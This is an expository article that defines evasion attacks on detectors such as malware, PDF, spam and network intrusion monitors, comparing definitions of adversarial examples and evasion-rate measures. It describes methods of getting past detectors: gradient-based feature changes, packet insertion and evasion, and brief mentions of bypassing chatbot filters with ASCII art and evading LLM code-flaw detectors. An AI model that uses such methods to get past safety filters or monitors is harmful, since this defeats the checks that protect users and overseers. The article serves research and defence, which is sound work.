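# Evasion attacks at test time: missed inputs that have a detected equivalent

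## Detectors, their errors, and attacks at test time

An evasion attack gets a harmful input past a detector by changing the input without changing the detector. A detector, such as an antivirus engine, network monitor, spam filter or phishing filter, labels each input harmful (positive) or benign (negative). Security engineers have used "evasion" in this sense since the 1990s, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it for attacks on trained models. Many writers apply the word to any harmful input that a detector misses, while a stricter definition covers only misses that have an equivalent version the detector catches.

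### From file to alert

A PDF sent as an email attachment can carry code that attacks the computer of whoever opens it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) worked with detectors for such files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*.

A parser first takes the file apart. A PDF is a hierarchy of linked objects, which can include scripts and whole programs, and keywords in the file give the type of each object. Feature extraction then counts how often each of about 100 keywords occurs and stores the counts as a list of numbers, the feature vector. The classifier receives only this vector. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, computes a score as a weighted sum of the counts, using weights learned in training. If the score reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alert.

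Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on malware detectors, write much the same chain in symbols. With slightly simplified notation, a file $z$ goes through an extraction function $\phi$, which yields a vector $x = \phi(z)$, and a classification function $g$ turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(z) = g(\phi(z)), \qquad \text{alert if } f(z) \ge \tau.$$

One can read the score as the estimated probability that the file is malicious; $\tau$ is the threshold. The features may be static, meaning the extractor computes them without running the file, or dynamic, meaning they record what the file does when it runs.

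Working systems use richer features than keyword counts. *EMBER2024* (2025) is a public dataset of 3,238,315 files for testing malware classifiers. Its features for Windows programs include header fields, properties of the digital signature, matches against 76 text patterns, and the parser's warnings and errors, so the feature vector also records problems in parsing the file. Systems also differ in how they turn a score into a decision. Some spam filters compare the score with two thresholds and label the message "spam", "ham" (legitimate mail) or "unsure", and some operators send the unsure cases to a person.

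The detection pipeline includes everything from the parser to the human reviewer. A harmful input can get through at any stage: the parser may misread the file, the features may omit the harmful part, the score may fall just below the threshold, or the reviewer may approve it.

### Four outcomes and a limit on false alarms

A detector with two labels has four possible outcomes. A harmful input that raises an alert is a true positive, and a benign input that raises none is a true negative. The two errors are the false positive, a benign input that raises an alert, and the false negative, a harmful input that raises none.

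According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the classifier released with the EMBER2024 data catches 94.48% of malicious test files at a threshold where it also flags 1% of benign ones. Suppose a company runs a million files through it, and one in a thousand is malicious.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 malicious files | 945 (true positives) | 55 (false negatives) |
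| 999,000 benign files | 9,990 (false positives) | 989,010 (true negatives) |

The company's analysts would get 10,935 alerts, about 91% of them false. A University of Texas lecture, *Intrusion Detection*, gives a cruder version of the same calculation. If 1% of network traffic is hostile and the detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds, about 92% of its alarms are false. This happens because attacks are rare, not because the detector is especially weak, and people stop reading alarms that are nearly always wrong. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, contrary to what people in the field had assumed.

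So an operator has reason to first fix the false-positive rate it can tolerate, $\alpha$, and then accept the detection rate that results. The threshold must lie above the scores of all but a share $\alpha$ of benign inputs, and the detector misses any harmful input that scores below it. It would miss none only if every harmful input outscored nearly all the benign ones, but the two ranges overlap because installers, encrypted archives and scripts have many legitimate uses. If the company above lowered its threshold to tolerate 2% false positives instead of 1%, it would get another 9,990 false alarms and catch at most 55 more malicious files.

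A detector sometimes misses a file but detects an equivalent one, even when nobody has tailored the missed file to the detector. A count of false negatives therefore does not measure how many attacks on the detector have succeeded.

### Attacks before and after the detector is finished

Test time is the period when a finished detector is in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls it the deployment stage, as distinct from the training stage, when an algorithm fits the model to examples. Poisoning is an attack on training, in which the attacker plants or alters examples or tampers with the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an early poisoning attack on a spam filter, in which the attacker sends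 messages that, once the filter has trained on them, raise the spam score of every word in a dictionary, so ordinary mail starts to look like spam.

An evasion attack uses an input the attacker has prepared and does not change the detector's weights or threshold. A poisoned detector, by contrast, can make errors even on inputs that nobody has altered. Backdoor attacks combine the two, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and then presents an input with that pattern at test time. Some test-time attacks are not evasion, such as sending many queries to copy the model or recover its training data.

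### What the attacker knows and may do

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, divides the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four has a white-box view. Few real attackers know this much, but designers test against this case because it gives an upper bound on the damage. An attacker who knows some of the four has a gray-box view. In the black-box case, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

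Evasion is easier when the detector returns its score, because the attacker can see whether each small change lowered it and keep the changes that did. If the detector returns only accept or reject, most changes have no visible effect, and she has to search for the point where the label flips. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, though a deployed detector may not let one person send that many. She can also avoid most of the queries by training her own model on similar data, attacking that surrogate, and trying the results on the real target, since attacks often transfer from one model to another.

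Black-box attacks still require some knowledge of the target, according to Biggio and Roli, although some papers claim that no substantial knowledge is needed. Biggio and Roli themselves classify these attacks as "zero knowledge", but they point out that the attacker always knows what task the detector performs and needs some idea of which changes would affect its features. Their example is a malware detector that analyzes programs as they run. Adding instructions that never execute cannot affect it, however many queries the attacker makes.

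Besides querying the detector, the attacker can change the input, within limits that depend on the application. For example, a spammer has to keep the message readable, and a malware author has to keep the program working. In a PDF, adding an object is easy but removing one without corrupting the file is hard, so an attacker can raise keyword counts but not lower them.

### How the word reached machine learning

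In network security of the late 1990s, evasion meant getting an attack past an intrusion detection system, often by exploiting differences in how the monitor and the receiving computer interpreted the same packets. This did not involve machine learning. Spam filters were among the first security tools to use machine learning, and so among the first learned detectors to be attacked. In 2004 Dalvi and co-authors, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could defeat a linear filter and keep the message readable by misspelling a few words typical of spam and adding a few typical of honest mail, starting with the words that carried the largest weights. Biggio and Roli date the field from this work, although Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li.

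Spammers could try to evade filters without changing their sales pitch. Around 2005, they began putting the text of their messages inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added visual noise to defeat the extraction, and defenders turned to classifiers trained on visual features.

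For a while researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. Šrndić and Laskov tested one on malicious PDFs in 2013 and found that their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of samples. Biggio and Roli explain why this was misleading: the attack suited linear classifiers, and surviving an attack designed for something else says little about a tailored one. The tailored one came the same year, from Biggio and colleagues, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. They posed evasion at test time as an optimisation problem. Let $x^0$ be the feature vector of a malicious PDF that the attacker wants to disguise, and let $g$ be the score:

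$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}, \quad x^0 \le x.$$

The distance $d$ counts the added keywords, $d_{\max}$ caps them, and the last condition allows only additions. The attacker seeks the lowest score she can reach, because an operator could catch an input just under the threshold by lowering the threshold slightly. To find that score, the algorithm follows the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest.

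The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs, with each detector's threshold set so that 0.5% of benign files raised an alarm. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The nonlinear version took more additions to evade. Neural networks seemed even harder to evade, but this was because their score hardly changed over large regions, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled the attack towards known benign files, it worked on these models too. Using the gradient alone, an attacker who did not know the trained model and built a surrogate from 100 samples labelled by the target did only slightly worse than one who knew the model. An experiment with 1,000 files and one set of features cannot give a failure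 rate for commercial products, but it did show that nonlinearity is not in itself a defence. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to overturn their own earlier finding.

### Vectors and files

The optimisation above searches over vectors, but an attacker has to send a real object. Security researchers therefore distinguish feature space, which contains the classifier's input vectors, from problem space, which contains real files, packets and texts. After finding a promising vector $x^*$, the attacker still needs a real file $z'$ that satisfies $\phi(z') = x^*$ and does the intended harm.

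Turning an altered feature vector back into a file is fairly easy when the features are keyword counts, since adding an object to the PDF raises the matching count. Biggio and colleagues relied on this and reported no test that ran the altered files. Other features are harder to reverse. With counts of short overlapping byte sequences, for example, one edit changes several counts together, and the ideal vector may not correspond to any file. Li and colleagues describe a case from Android, where an app must declare the permissions it uses. Deleting a declaration may improve the vector for the attacker, but the app then fails with an error when it runs. Images pose much less of a problem, because a deep network's features are the pixels themselves. Methods that work well on images have therefore produced impossible inputs when researchers applied them to network traffic.

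### Which misses are evasion?

The term "adversarial example" comes from image research. While studying how deep networks represent pictures, Szegedy and co-authors found, independently of Biggio's group, that changes almost invisible to people could alter a network's answer, and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues connect this term to evasion attacks, which they define as attacks that aim to generate adversarial examples, samples whose classification the attacker can change to a class of her choice, often with minimal perturbation. Their glossary describes an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" of a model at deployment. This March 2025 wording is current, since NIST's catalogue entry for the taxonomy records a corrected file from April 2025 and no newer edition.

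The word "modified" here presupposes an original but does not specify how the original and the altered version must be related. For pictures, it is enough to require a small distance between the two. That requirement works poorly for spam or malware, where an attacker may rewrite most of a file as long as it keeps working, and Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimally perturbed. Vassilev and colleagues come closer to the relation that matters in a remark about chatbots. A chatbot that blocks a forbidden word may answer if the user spells the word out as a picture made of typed characters. The two prompts look nothing alike, but Vassilev and colleagues put the semantic distance between them at zero and hold that the chatbot should have treated them the same.

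*EMBER2024* sets apart 6,315 malicious files as a "challenge set". At first, none of the antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with many such products, detected these files. The dataset's own classifier also does substantially worse on them than on the ordinary test files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes them as having "evaded" the products. Some may be repackaged copies of programs that the same products already caught, while others may be new malware that the products would have missed in any form its author gave it. The table of four outcomes counts both kinds as false negatives, so it doesn't show which of them count as evasion.

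## What makes a missed input an evading one

An input evades a detector if it is harmful, the detector labels it benign, and the detector would raise an alert on an equivalent version of it. To write this formally, let $y(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ is harmful and 0 if it is benign, and let $D(x)$ be 1 if the detector raises an alert on $x$ and 0 if it does not. The symbol $\sim$ stands for semantic equivalence, so $x' \sim x$ means that the two inputs are the same in the respects that matter, such as what a program does when it runs. Then $x$ is an evading input if

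$$y(x) = 1, \qquad D(x) = 0, \qquad \text{and} \quad D(x') = 1 \ \text{ for some } x' \sim x.$$

The conditions on $y(x)$ and $D(x)$ make $x$ a false negative. A false negative is evading if the detector catches at least one equivalent version of it. Otherwise, it is a uniform miss.

For this to work, the relation has to sort inputs into separate classes. Every input must be equivalent to itself, equivalence must run in both directions, and two inputs equivalent to a third must be equivalent to each other. Text researchers often use a similarity score instead, which need not have these properties. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes a method by Ribeiro and co-authors that accepts a paraphrase if a paraphrasing model is at least 0.8 times as likely to produce it as to repeat the original sentence. A chain of paraphrases could pass this test at every step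 and still end far from the original meaning. The relation must also never make a harmful input equivalent to a benign one, because then the alert on $x'$ might be a false alarm.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) use a very similar pairing in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*. Their detectors look for security flaws in source code, so the "harmful" input is a flawed program. They write $q$ for a flawed program that the detector catches and $q^+$ for a rewritten version that behaves the same, keeps the flaw and gets past the detector. Here $q^+$ is an evading input and $q$ is its detected equivalent. They start from $q$ and rewrite it, whereas the definition above starts from the missed input and requires only that a detected equivalent exists, regardless of who made either input or which came first.

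### Ten files from four programs

Suppose ten malicious files come from four programs, P, Q, R and S, and files from the same program behave identically. The files from each program then form one equivalence class.

| Program | Detected files | Missed files | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | evading |
| Q | 0 | 2 | uniform |
| R | 2 | 0 | none |
| S | 1 | 1 | evading |

Two of the detector's four false negatives are evading, and the other two are uniform misses. Four of the six detected files (three from P and one from S) have an undetected equivalent, so an attacker holding one of them could get through by switching versions. Switching would not help an attacker with a file from R, because every version in R is detected, and it would be unnecessary with a file from Q, because the detector already misses every version in Q.

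These counts depend on both the relation and the detector. Suppose P and Q both steal passwords, and Q also copies itself to other computers. An analyst who cares only about the stolen passwords would put P and Q in one class. The two files from Q would have detected equivalents among the files from P, so all four misses would be evading. An analyst who counts only byte-for-byte copies as equivalent would put every file in its own class, and none of the misses would be evading. The detector's ten answers are the same in each case. Merging harmful classes can turn uniform misses into evading inputs but never the reverse, because a detected equivalent remains one after the merger.

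The number of evading inputs can also rise when the detector improves. If the vendor adds a signature that catches one of Q's two files, the detector misses three files instead of four. But Q's other file now has a detected equivalent, so the number of evading inputs rises from two to three.

### When no input evades

A detector has no evading inputs exactly when, within each harmful class, it either detects every input or misses every input. A missed input in such a class has no detected equivalent, so it is not evading. If a harmful class contains both detected and missed inputs, the missed ones are evading.

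Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, prove a general version of this. They apply it to software that identifies who wrote a piece of source code, which a programmer can fool by rewriting the code without changing what it does. They treat each input as a point on a graph and draw an arrow from one point to another when a permitted change turns the first input into the second. Points linked by arrows, regardless of direction, form a connected component. The classifier is robust to every sequence of permitted changes within a component if and only if it gives every input in that component the same label.

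One way to build such a classifier is to choose one standard version of each component and convert every input to it before classification. In the example, the detector would then give one answer per program. If it detects the standard versions of P and S, it misses only Q's two files. If it misses both standard versions, it misses eight of the ten files. No input is evading in either case. Wang and colleagues also train the classifier on the standard versions. They report that this raised accuracy on altered programs by more than 45% over adversarial training, the usual defence of training on altered examples, and took under 12 hours instead of more than 20 days.

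The conversion causes errors if it merges inputs that ought to get different labels. Wang and colleagues mention that ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion, can have the same static features as a harmless zip tool. If a conversion mapped 30 ransomware files and 70 zip tools to one standard version, the detector would have to either miss all 30 or raise 70 false alarms. A relation that never treats harmful and harmless inputs as equivalent would keep the two apart, but a practical conversion procedure might not.

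A detector can also be constant on a class because of what its features leave out. *Market Signal Injection* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models that set prices, proves a short lemma that if a detector's output depends only on certain features, changing the input without changing those features leaves the output the same. Biggio and Roli's example of never-executed instructions is a case of this. The lemma doesn't establish whether the constant output is correct.

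A detector that never raises an alert, or always raises one, is constant on every class and so has no evading inputs. The number of evading inputs therefore means little without the miss rate and the false-positive rate. Researchers have handled such detectors in different ways. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines one measure of robustness, the average change needed to alter a classifier's answer, only for classifiers that give more than one answer. In *Easy to Fool?* (2019), Ehteshamifar, Gross and colleagues set the success of an evasion technique to zero when the scanner flags nothing, which would give a scanner that detects nothing a perfect result. They avoided most of this problem by excluding commercial scanners on the VirusTotal service that detected none of the attacks in the study.

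The same study shows why false alarms matter here. Ehteshamifar and colleagues tested 41 PDF scanners on 1,395 malicious documents made with 19 evasion techniques, alone and in combination. Only SAFE-PDF withstood all of them, but it also flagged 34.57% of the 81 benign documents, the highest share of any scanner in the study.

### Measuring an attack

Researchers usually measure an attack from the other direction. They start with detected harmful inputs, called seeds, and count how many of them the attack can turn into undetected equivalents:

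$$\text{evasion rate} = \frac{\text{detected seeds for which the attack finds an undetected equivalent}}{\text{all detected seeds}}.$$

If the ten files are the only available versions, the evasion rate cannot exceed 4/6, or 67%, because R's two files have no undetected equivalent. The share of misses that are evading, 2/4 or 50%, is a different quantity, which describes a set of misses and does not require an attack.

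*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), a study of language models that look for flaws in code, uses the same denominator and also reports how far the detection rate falls. In the example, the detector catches six files of ten. An attacker who always sends the best available version would get four of those six through, so the detection rate would drop from 60% to 20%. The detection rate under attack includes the files the detector missed from the start, so it is closer to what an operator would experience, while the evasion rate, four of six, measures only what the attack contributed.

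Published figures often use other denominators. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) tests Foundation-Sec, a language model for security work, on rewritten versions of malicious scripts that the model had first classified correctly. In the more conservative part of the benchmark, the model detected 38 of 44 rewritten scripts. All six misses are evading inputs if the rewriting preserved behaviour. But 6/44 is a share of variants, not an evasion rate, because one seed can have several variants. Li, Tang and colleagues report that rewriting raised one detector's false-negative rate from 9.9% to 68.1%. The 68.1% figure covers rewritten versions of every flawed program in the test, including programs the detector had already missed in their original form.

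The numerator depends on what counts as equivalent. Ehteshamifar and colleagues opened each document in a vulnerable version of Adobe Reader to confirm that the attack still worked. However, some of their techniques make the attack conditional on, for example, the user scrolling to a certain page or the time of day, and the researchers arranged for the condition to hold during the check. On a computer where it does not hold, the attack in the original document runs but the one in the altered document does not. They acknowledge that this can reduce an attack's chance of success but do not measure the reduction. If equivalence requires the same behaviour on every computer, these documents are not equivalent to the originals.

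An evasion rate is also a lower bound. Finding one detected equivalent proves that a miss is evading, and finding one undetected equivalent shows that a seed is open to evasion. Ruling out either would require the detector's output on every equivalent input, and a program has infinitely many equivalents. A failed search may only mean that the search was weak, as when an attack designed for linear classifiers made a nonlinear one look safe.

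### Evading inputs without an attacker

The definition does not refer to an attacker. Suppose a programmer builds the same malicious program with two compilers, and the detector catches only one file. The missed file is an evading input, even if the programmer has never heard of the detector.

Ehteshamifar and colleagues also found that most of their evasion techniques sometimes backfired, meaning that a scanner that had missed the plain document detected the disguised one. By the definition, the plain document was an evading input for that scanner, even though it had no disguise. They suggest that some scanners treat the added code, such as a check of the computer's language setting, as a sign of malice. The effect was fairly rare, occurring in only three of the scanners that do not open the document and only one of those that do.

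An input is "evading" only relative to a particular detector and a particular notion of equivalence, and an evasion attack is a search for such an input. An update to the detector can therefore change whether a file is evading, even if the file stays the same. An evading file stops evading if the detector starts to catch it, and a uniform miss becomes evading if the detector starts to catch one of its equivalents but still misses the file itself.

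The distinction between the two kinds of miss is useful mainly to the defender. Nelson and colleagues (2010) note in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that every known detection technique has blind spots, which are classes of malicious activity that it fails to detect. Such a class consists of uniform misses, and the defender needs new features, new training examples or a new rule to catch any of it. With an evading input, the detector already catches another version of the input, so the defender can look for the difference between the two that removed the alert.

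*Cutting the Fuse* (2025) describes a tool for answering this question automatically for intrusion detectors that examine provenance graphs, records of how processes, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. The researchers take the graph of a known attack and add harmless-looking activity until the detector misses it. The tool then searches for the smallest part of the graph whose removal brings the alert back. An analyst checks the result before the detector trains on it, since training on bad examples could cause more false alarms. The researchers know that a detected version exists because they began with one, but a defender who finds a file in the wild may have no detected version to compare it with.

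### The inert marker

A serious objection to letting any detected equivalent count is that a malicious file that the detector misses could qualify as an evading input just because someone can add unused code to it. If the added code is something the detector always flags, and it sits where it never runs, the new file behaves exactly like the old one but raises an alert. The old file therefore has a detected equivalent.

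The same trick would work on almost any miss. Both of Q's files would become evading, and almost no uniform misses would remain, only inputs with no room for a marker and inputs to detectors that ignore code that never runs. "Evading input" would then mean little more than "false negative". The problem seems to be a practical one, since an addition unrelated to the original harm also seems to have triggered the alert in the scanners that flagged disguised PDFs after missing the plain ones.

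One repair is to require the detected equivalent to be a natural seed, meaning a file collected from real use rather than constructed for the purpose. A file with an inserted marker would not qualify. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask a related question about attacks in general, namely where the starting point comes from and whether the attacker gets to choose it. The repair's weakness is that it depends on what people happen to have collected. An attacker may test twenty drafts in private and release only the one that passes. Nobody collects the detected drafts, so the released file would count as a uniform miss, although it came from the kind of search that "evasion" usually describes.

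Another repair is to restrict the changes that can link two equivalent inputs. Li, Tang and colleagues distinguish all the changes that preserve a program's behaviour from the smaller set available to the attacker. In their experiments, the attacker has eight transformations from an existing tool, such as splitting one function into two. They exclude deliberate obfuscation, because users may refuse unreadable code from a stranger. Under this repair, $x$ is evading only if permitted changes can turn a detected input into $x$. If the attacker can add material but not remove it, the marker no longer matters, because turning the marked file back into the original would require a deletion. Changes that cannot be reversed do not give an equivalence relation, a complication that arises with Windows malware. If the attacker may delete unused code, the objection applies again. The result also depends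 on the list of permitted changes, so a new rewriting tool could turn a uniform miss into an evading input.

The two repairs can be combined. Let $S$ be a collection of natural seeds, and write $s \to^* x$ if some sequence of permitted changes leads from $s$ to $x$. Then $x$ is evading if

$$y(x) = 1, \quad D(x) = 0, \quad \text{and} \quad D(s) = 1 \ \text{ for some } s \in S \text{ with } s \sim x \text{ and } s \to^* x.$$

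A check on benign inputs would also help. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* applies its code changes to harmless functions and finds that every function the models had correctly labelled benign keeps that label. The paper does this to show that the attack adds no false positives, but the same check would expose a marker, meaning added content that triggers the detector by itself. If known-bad code were inserted into harmless files, the detector would flag them too, so an alert on a harmful file with the same insertion would not be evidence that the detector had recognized the original harm.

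Most attack experiments already meet the stricter definition because they start with detected malware from a collection and apply a fixed set of changes. The objection matters more when someone starts from a set of misses, such as the 6,315 files in EMBER2024's challenge set, and asks how many are evading. If the definition allows any equivalent, nearly all of them could count as evading, whatever they contain.

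### Small changes to a correctly classified input

The best-known rival definition requires the altered input to stay close to the original. In *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey of attacks on deep networks, Yuan, He and colleagues call a small perturbation "a fundamental premise". In their formulation, the attacker looks for the differently labeled input $x'$ nearest to the original $x$. A textbook page from eCampusOntario also requires the perturbation to be minimal.

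The definition based on small perturbations and the one based on equivalence can disagree in both directions. A malware author may rewrite most of a detected program, keep its behaviour and get it past the detector. The result is an evading input, even though the change was large. Conversely, altering one byte may stop a malicious program from running. If the detector then labels the file benign, a small perturbation has changed the prediction, but the label is correct because the file no longer does any harm.

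In the workshop talk *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, Evans (2018) calls the small-perturbation version the "Biggio" definition, although Biggio had already rejected it. Evans objects to it on three grounds. Every model with a boundary between classes has inputs close to that boundary, so every such model has adversarial examples. The limit on the size of the change restricts the attacker unnaturally. The definition also gives all adversarial examples equal value. Of the workshop papers he could classify by definition, six used this one and three used the one he preferred.

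A theorem by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, gives some numerical support to the first objection. They consider inputs that are strings of $n$ bits, all equally likely, and a classifier that errs on 1% of them. Whatever the classifier and the task, changing about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits per input is enough to raise the error to 50%, which is about 117 changes for 10,000 bits. Real images and files are not uniformly random strings, as they point out, so the result does not carry over directly.

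*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a different reason for keeping changes small. A researcher who alters a picture needs to know the new picture's correct label, and asking a person about every altered picture is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the researcher can assume that the label stays the same. On this account, closeness is a proxy for belonging to the same class, and the permitted change should be as large as possible while the label still holds. For malware, Goodfellow suggests transformations that preserve what the code does, so the altered program is equivalent to the original.

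Diochnos and colleagues also show that "adversarial example" has had three formal meanings, which differ in what one compares the new prediction with. Suppose an attacker changes $x$ into $x'$. Using the symbols from above, the three conditions are:

- prediction change: $D(x') \neq D(x)$, so the detector's answer has changed;
- corrupted instance: $D(x') \neq y(x)$, so the new answer is wrong for the original input;
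- error region: $D(x') \neq y(x')$, so the new answer is wrong for the new input.

The prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region conditions coincide if the detector was right about $x$ and the change did not alter the true label. Both are true when an attacker turns a detected harmful input into an undetected equivalent, so an evading input meets all three conditions relative to its detected equivalent. The broken program meets the prediction-change and corrupted-instance conditions but not the error-region condition. A uniform miss, compared with any of its equivalents, meets every condition except prediction change. A researcher who uses the error-region condition, as Diochnos and colleagues recommend, would therefore count both evading inputs and uniform misses.

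*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) objects that the error-region condition is usually impossible to measure, because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. It uses the corrupted-instance condition instead. The objection is weaker in malware research, where researchers can run the altered file and see what it does.

### Any input meant to cause a mistake

Goodfellow, who says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper that introduced them, now prefers to define them much more broadly, as inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. They don't have to be slightly altered versions of clean inputs. His example is his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, a setting he chose because it might confuse an image classifier. The model errs when its output differs from the true answer, which human perception only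 approximates. An input counts as adversarial even if the model gets it right. If only successful attempts counted, he argues, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%, which would be useless for comparing models.

Under the equivalence definition, every evading input is a miss, so the definition includes the attack's success. The evasion rate is still informative because it is divided by the number of seeds, including those for which the attack found no evading input.

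If someone writes malware from scratch to get past a detector, and the detector would miss every version of it, the malware is an adversarial example under Goodfellow's definition but a uniform miss here. A file that gets through because of its author's choice of compiler is evading here, but under Goodfellow's definition it is an ordinary mistake, because nobody designed it to mislead the detector. Applying his definition requires knowing the author's intent, which a defender often cannot determine from the file. Applying the equivalence definition requires finding a detected version, which can be just as hard.

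Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, adopt this definition and question whether security research should treat misses with a detected equivalent separately at all. They contrast two kinds of attacker. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get that particular match past the copyright filter. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. The unaltered broadcast is the detected equivalent, so the definition fits well. Other attackers only need some input that carries the right content or does the right harm. A spammer who would be happy to get any advertisement through the filter has no reason to prefer a disguised version of a blocked message to a new message that the filter has never caught in any form.

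This is a good argument against measuring security by evading inputs alone. If a detector had no evading inputs but many uniform misses, such a spammer would use the uniform misses. The defender still has a reason to separate the two kinds of miss, because they need different repairs.

### A variant whose behaviour an oracle confirms

Evans's definition is the closest of the three rivals. It starts from a seed $x$ and calls $x'$ an adversarial example if the classifier gives $x'$ the label the attacker wants and $x'$ shares the seed's relevant behaviour. For malware, that means a variant that keeps the seed's malicious behaviour but that the detector labels benign. An oracle, such as a sandbox that runs each file and records what it does, compares their behaviour. The two files can differ in every other way.

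The remaining difference is that Evans does not require the detector to catch the seed. If the detector misses the seed, the seed itself meets his conditions, and so does every missed variant of it, even when the detector misses all of them. This difference disappears in experiments that start only with detected seeds.

Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, make this feature explicit. They call a sample "evading" if the detector accepts it and a separate tester finds it malicious, and they add that an attacker whose original sample already passes has "trivially met the goal". Their tester also checks a weaker condition than Evans's oracle does, since it reports whether the sample is malicious, not whether it does the same harm as the original. *Market Signal Injection* departs further from the equivalence definition. It defines an attack as evading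 a detector on a set of inputs if the detector raises no alert on any of them, before or after the change. An input with a detected original, the standard case of evasion here, would fail that condition.

The table compares the definitions on four files.

| File | Equivalence | Small perturbation | Goodfellow | Evans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected malware, heavily rewritten on purpose until the detector misses it, with the same behaviour | yes | no | yes | yes |
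| New malware, designed to get through, that the detector misses in every version | no | no | yes | yes, from a missed seed |
| Malware missed because of an innocent choice of compiler, with a detected version from another compiler | yes | only if the two files are close | no | yes, with the detected version as seed |
| Detected malware that an attacker tried to disguise with a one-byte change, which broke it | no | yes | yes, as a failed attempt | no |

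Both the equivalence definition and Evans's depend on judging correctly that two inputs are the same. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) examines what happens in text research when a model gets that judgement wrong. Suppose a similarity model accepts a new sentence as a paraphrase although its meaning has changed, and the classifier labels the two sentences differently. This counts as a successful attack, but the classifier may have been right. The paper calls the new sentence a second-order adversarial example because it fools the similarity model used to check the attack. If the sentence is no longer harmful, it is not a false negative, and the evasion rate counts one success too many in its numerator.

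## Network intrusion detection and the receiver's reading of packets

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic to the computers it protects. The usual, passive kind reads a copy of each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, and has to work out from it what the receiving computer will do with the original. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, called this method "fundamentally flawed".

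*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* identifies two weaknesses in passive network monitoring. The first, which makes evasion possible, is that packets do not contain enough information to determine what is happening on the receiving computer. The second is that a passive monitor is "fail-open", meaning that traffic keeps flowing if the monitor stops working. An attacker who overloads the monitor gets every stream through in every form, so overloading disables the detector rather than finding an input that evades it.

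### Two readings of the same packets

A sender splits a message into numbered packets, and the receiver puts them back in order. Some packets arrive twice, damaged or with overlapping contents, and operating systems differ in which ones they keep. The monitor may also not know whether a packet reached the receiver, because each packet has a counter that limits how many routers it can pass through.

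*IDS Evasion Part I* (2011), a blog post for new analysts, defines two ways an attacker can use these differences. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver rejects. In an evasion attack, the monitor rejects a packet that the receiver accepts. The post's example of insertion is a monitor that does not verify checksums, the numbers a receiver uses to recognise damaged packets.

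Suppose a monitor raises an alert on the word FIRE, and each packet carries one letter. In an insertion attack, the sender adds a damaged packet containing a Q. The receiver discards it and reads FIRE, but a monitor that does not check for damage reads FIQRE and raises no alert. In an evasion attack, in Ptacek and Newsham's narrow sense, the monitor discards the R for a reason that does not apply to the receiver, so it reads FIE while the receiver reads FIRE. Both streams are evading inputs under the definition based on equivalence, because the monitor would detect the same word sent plainly.

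Two streams are equivalent here if they leave the receiver in the same state. Writing $R(x)$ for the receiver's state after stream $x$,

$$x \sim x' \quad \text{exactly when} \quad R(x) = R(x').$$

The monitor applies its rules to its own reconstruction of the stream, so it can flag one stream and miss another that the receiver treats as the same.

Whether two streams are equivalent depends on the receiver. Two packets may carry different letters, say R and Q, for the same position in a message. If one operating system keeps the packet that arrived first and another keeps the later one, the same stream delivers the attack to one computer and nonsense to the other.

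### A standard form for traffic

A monitor could try to imitate every receiver exactly, but it would have to know the operating system and network position of every computer it protects. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich described a different remedy, traffic normalisation, in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001). A device called a normaliser sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites packets before they reach the monitor or the receiver. For example, it discards damaged packets, and if two packets contain data for the same position in the stream, it forwards only one version. The receiver gets only that version, so the normaliser does not need to predict which one the receiver would have kept.

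Let $N(x)$ be the standard form of the stream $x$. The monitor now labels $N(x)$, so

$$N(x) = N(x') \quad \Rightarrow \quad D(N(x)) = D(N(x')).$$

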